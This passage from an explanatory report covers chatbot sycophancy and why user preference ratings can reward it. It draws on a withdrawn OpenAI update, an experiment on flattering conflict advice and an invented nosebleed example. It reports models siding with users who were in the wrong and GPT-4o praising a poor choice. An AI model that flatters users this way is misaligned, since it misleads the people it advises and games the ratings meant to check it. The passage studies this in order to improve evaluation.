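This one incident shows that a chatbot can pass a company's offline tests, please its trial users and still have a fault serious enough for the company to withdraw it. It's unclear how often this happens, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other updates did well in A/B tests and caused no trouble. It's also unclear whether the thumbs ratings were the main cause, since OpenAI made several changes at once and published no experiment that separated them. The expert testers' unease was justified this time, but they may have felt the same about updates that turned out well. Users' feedback after the release helped reveal the fault, so the failure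 lay as much in what the small trial measured as in users' judgement.

Memory may make sycophancy harder to detect in tests, because raters who start a fresh conversation with an anonymous chatbot would not see any sycophancy that memory causes. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it does so generally. In experiments on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before a message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

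### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both how people rate flattering advice and how it affects their intentions. They first tested how often 11 models take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint lists the models as GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open models.

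The researchers gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts in which the community had decided against the writer. The models had to choose one of two verdicts, without the qualifications they might add in an ordinary chat, and on average they sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply said visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

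In three experiments, 2,405 people received either flattering or disapproving advice. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a single reply. In one of these, the researchers varied how warm the reply sounded, and in the other, they varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

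The table shows the estimated effect of flattering advice compared with disapproving advice, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating by the participant | Reading, tone varied | Reading, source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
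| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to flattering advice about a conflict, even though it made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When they wrote to the other person involved, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering advice.

These differences probably exaggerate the effect of flattery alone. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Part of the difference may come from the second version's harshness. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Participants also didn't compare the two versions side by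 side, so the results don't show how many people would choose flattery over honest, tactful advice.

It is also unclear how much harm the flattering advice did. Participants reported their intentions straight after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in the Reddit conflicts, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

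A low rating also doesn't mean that a reply had little influence. In the experiment that varied the supposed source, participants rated the same replies 0.64 points higher in quality when they believed a person had written them. But the supposed source made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

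Most preference studies collect ratings before users have acted on the answers. For example, a shopper might ask two chatbots whether a camera can film underwater. Chatbot A wrongly says yes, while chatbot B correctly says no and suggests a more expensive model. The shopper prefers A's answer, buys the camera and ruins it on holiday. If asked again after the holiday, the shopper would rate A's answer much lower.

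*RLHS* (2025) proposes training models on feedback that is closer to the later rating. The method simulates what could happen after the user follows the advice, then collects feedback based on that outcome. This is much faster than waiting for real consequences, but the feedback is only as reliable as the simulation. If the simulation leaves out the fact that the camera leaks, A's answer would still get a good rating.

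Measuring real outcomes is also difficult. A student's exam result depends on much more than one conversation with a chatbot, so researchers need to assign chatbots at random and follow many students to detect a difference. Users who have lost interest may also stop answering surveys, leaving mostly satisfied users in the data.

Some later measures still reflect enjoyment rather than benefit. Return rates are one example, since participants in all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to the flattering adviser. Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weight more heavily after the GPT-4o update, has a similar limit, because a user who never discovers that advice was wrong may stay satisfied for years.

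### Where preference works and how to narrow the gap

For some qualities, the user's preference is very close to what researchers want to measure. If people enjoy talking to one chatbot more than another, no expert can show that they are mistaken about their own enjoyment. The same is largely true of whether a reply is interesting or has a pleasant tone. However, enjoying one chat doesn't show how someone will feel after a month of using the chatbot.

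Extra time can greatly improve accuracy. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for the reading task. People can therefore answer these questions well, although readers given three minutes and a persuasive argument often got them wrong.

Asking raters to look for errors can also change their overall verdict. In Hosking and colleagues' data, workers who had checked a text for specific errors gave quality scores that depended more on those errors than other workers' scores did. This helps only with errors the workers notice, and they noticed very few in assertive texts.

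Adding more raters helps if each one is more likely to be right than wrong. If five people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 68% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, because the wrong answer is more persuasive, the majority will be right 32% of the time, and adding more raters will make the wrong result look more certain.

### A false answer that wins the vote

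In an invented example, a user writes, "I get a lot of nosebleeds and always tilt my head back. How long should I stay like that?" Chatbot A replies that the user is doing exactly the right thing and should stay in that position for ten minutes. Chatbot B correctly advises leaning forward, so that blood doesn't run down the throat, and pinching the soft part of the nose for ten to fifteen minutes.

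Suppose that 100 people compare the answers. Thirty know the correct first aid and choose B. The other 70 don't, and 80% of them choose A because it sounds confident and supportive. A wins 56 to 44. The table shows the results under other protocols, assuming that 90% of the uninformed raters find the correct advice when they have a first-aid guide and enough time to read it.

| Protocol | Share of votes for A |
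|---|---|
| "Which answer do you prefer?", 100 raters | 56% |
| "Which answer do you prefer?", 1,000 raters | 56% |
| "Which answer is more accurate?", no sources | 56% |
| "Which answer is more accurate?", first-aid guide and time to read it | about 6% |

Asking the 70 uninformed raters about accuracy doesn't help unless they are also given new information, because they would still rely on how the answers sound. A trained first-aider would catch the error without the guide. Asking the user the next day might not reveal it, because most nosebleeds stop by themselves and the user would probably report that A's advice had worked.

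Even the protocol with the guide could fail to reveal chatbot A's false answers if researchers reported only an overall win rate. Suppose that 5% of messages contain a misconception of this kind and the two chatbots are equally good on the rest. A's overall win rate would be 50.3% with quick preferences and 47.8% with careful checking. Distinguishing 47.8% from 50% would take about 4,000 independent votes, although A gives a false answer to one message in 20. By counting false answers separately, researchers could detect the problem after checking a few hundred messages.
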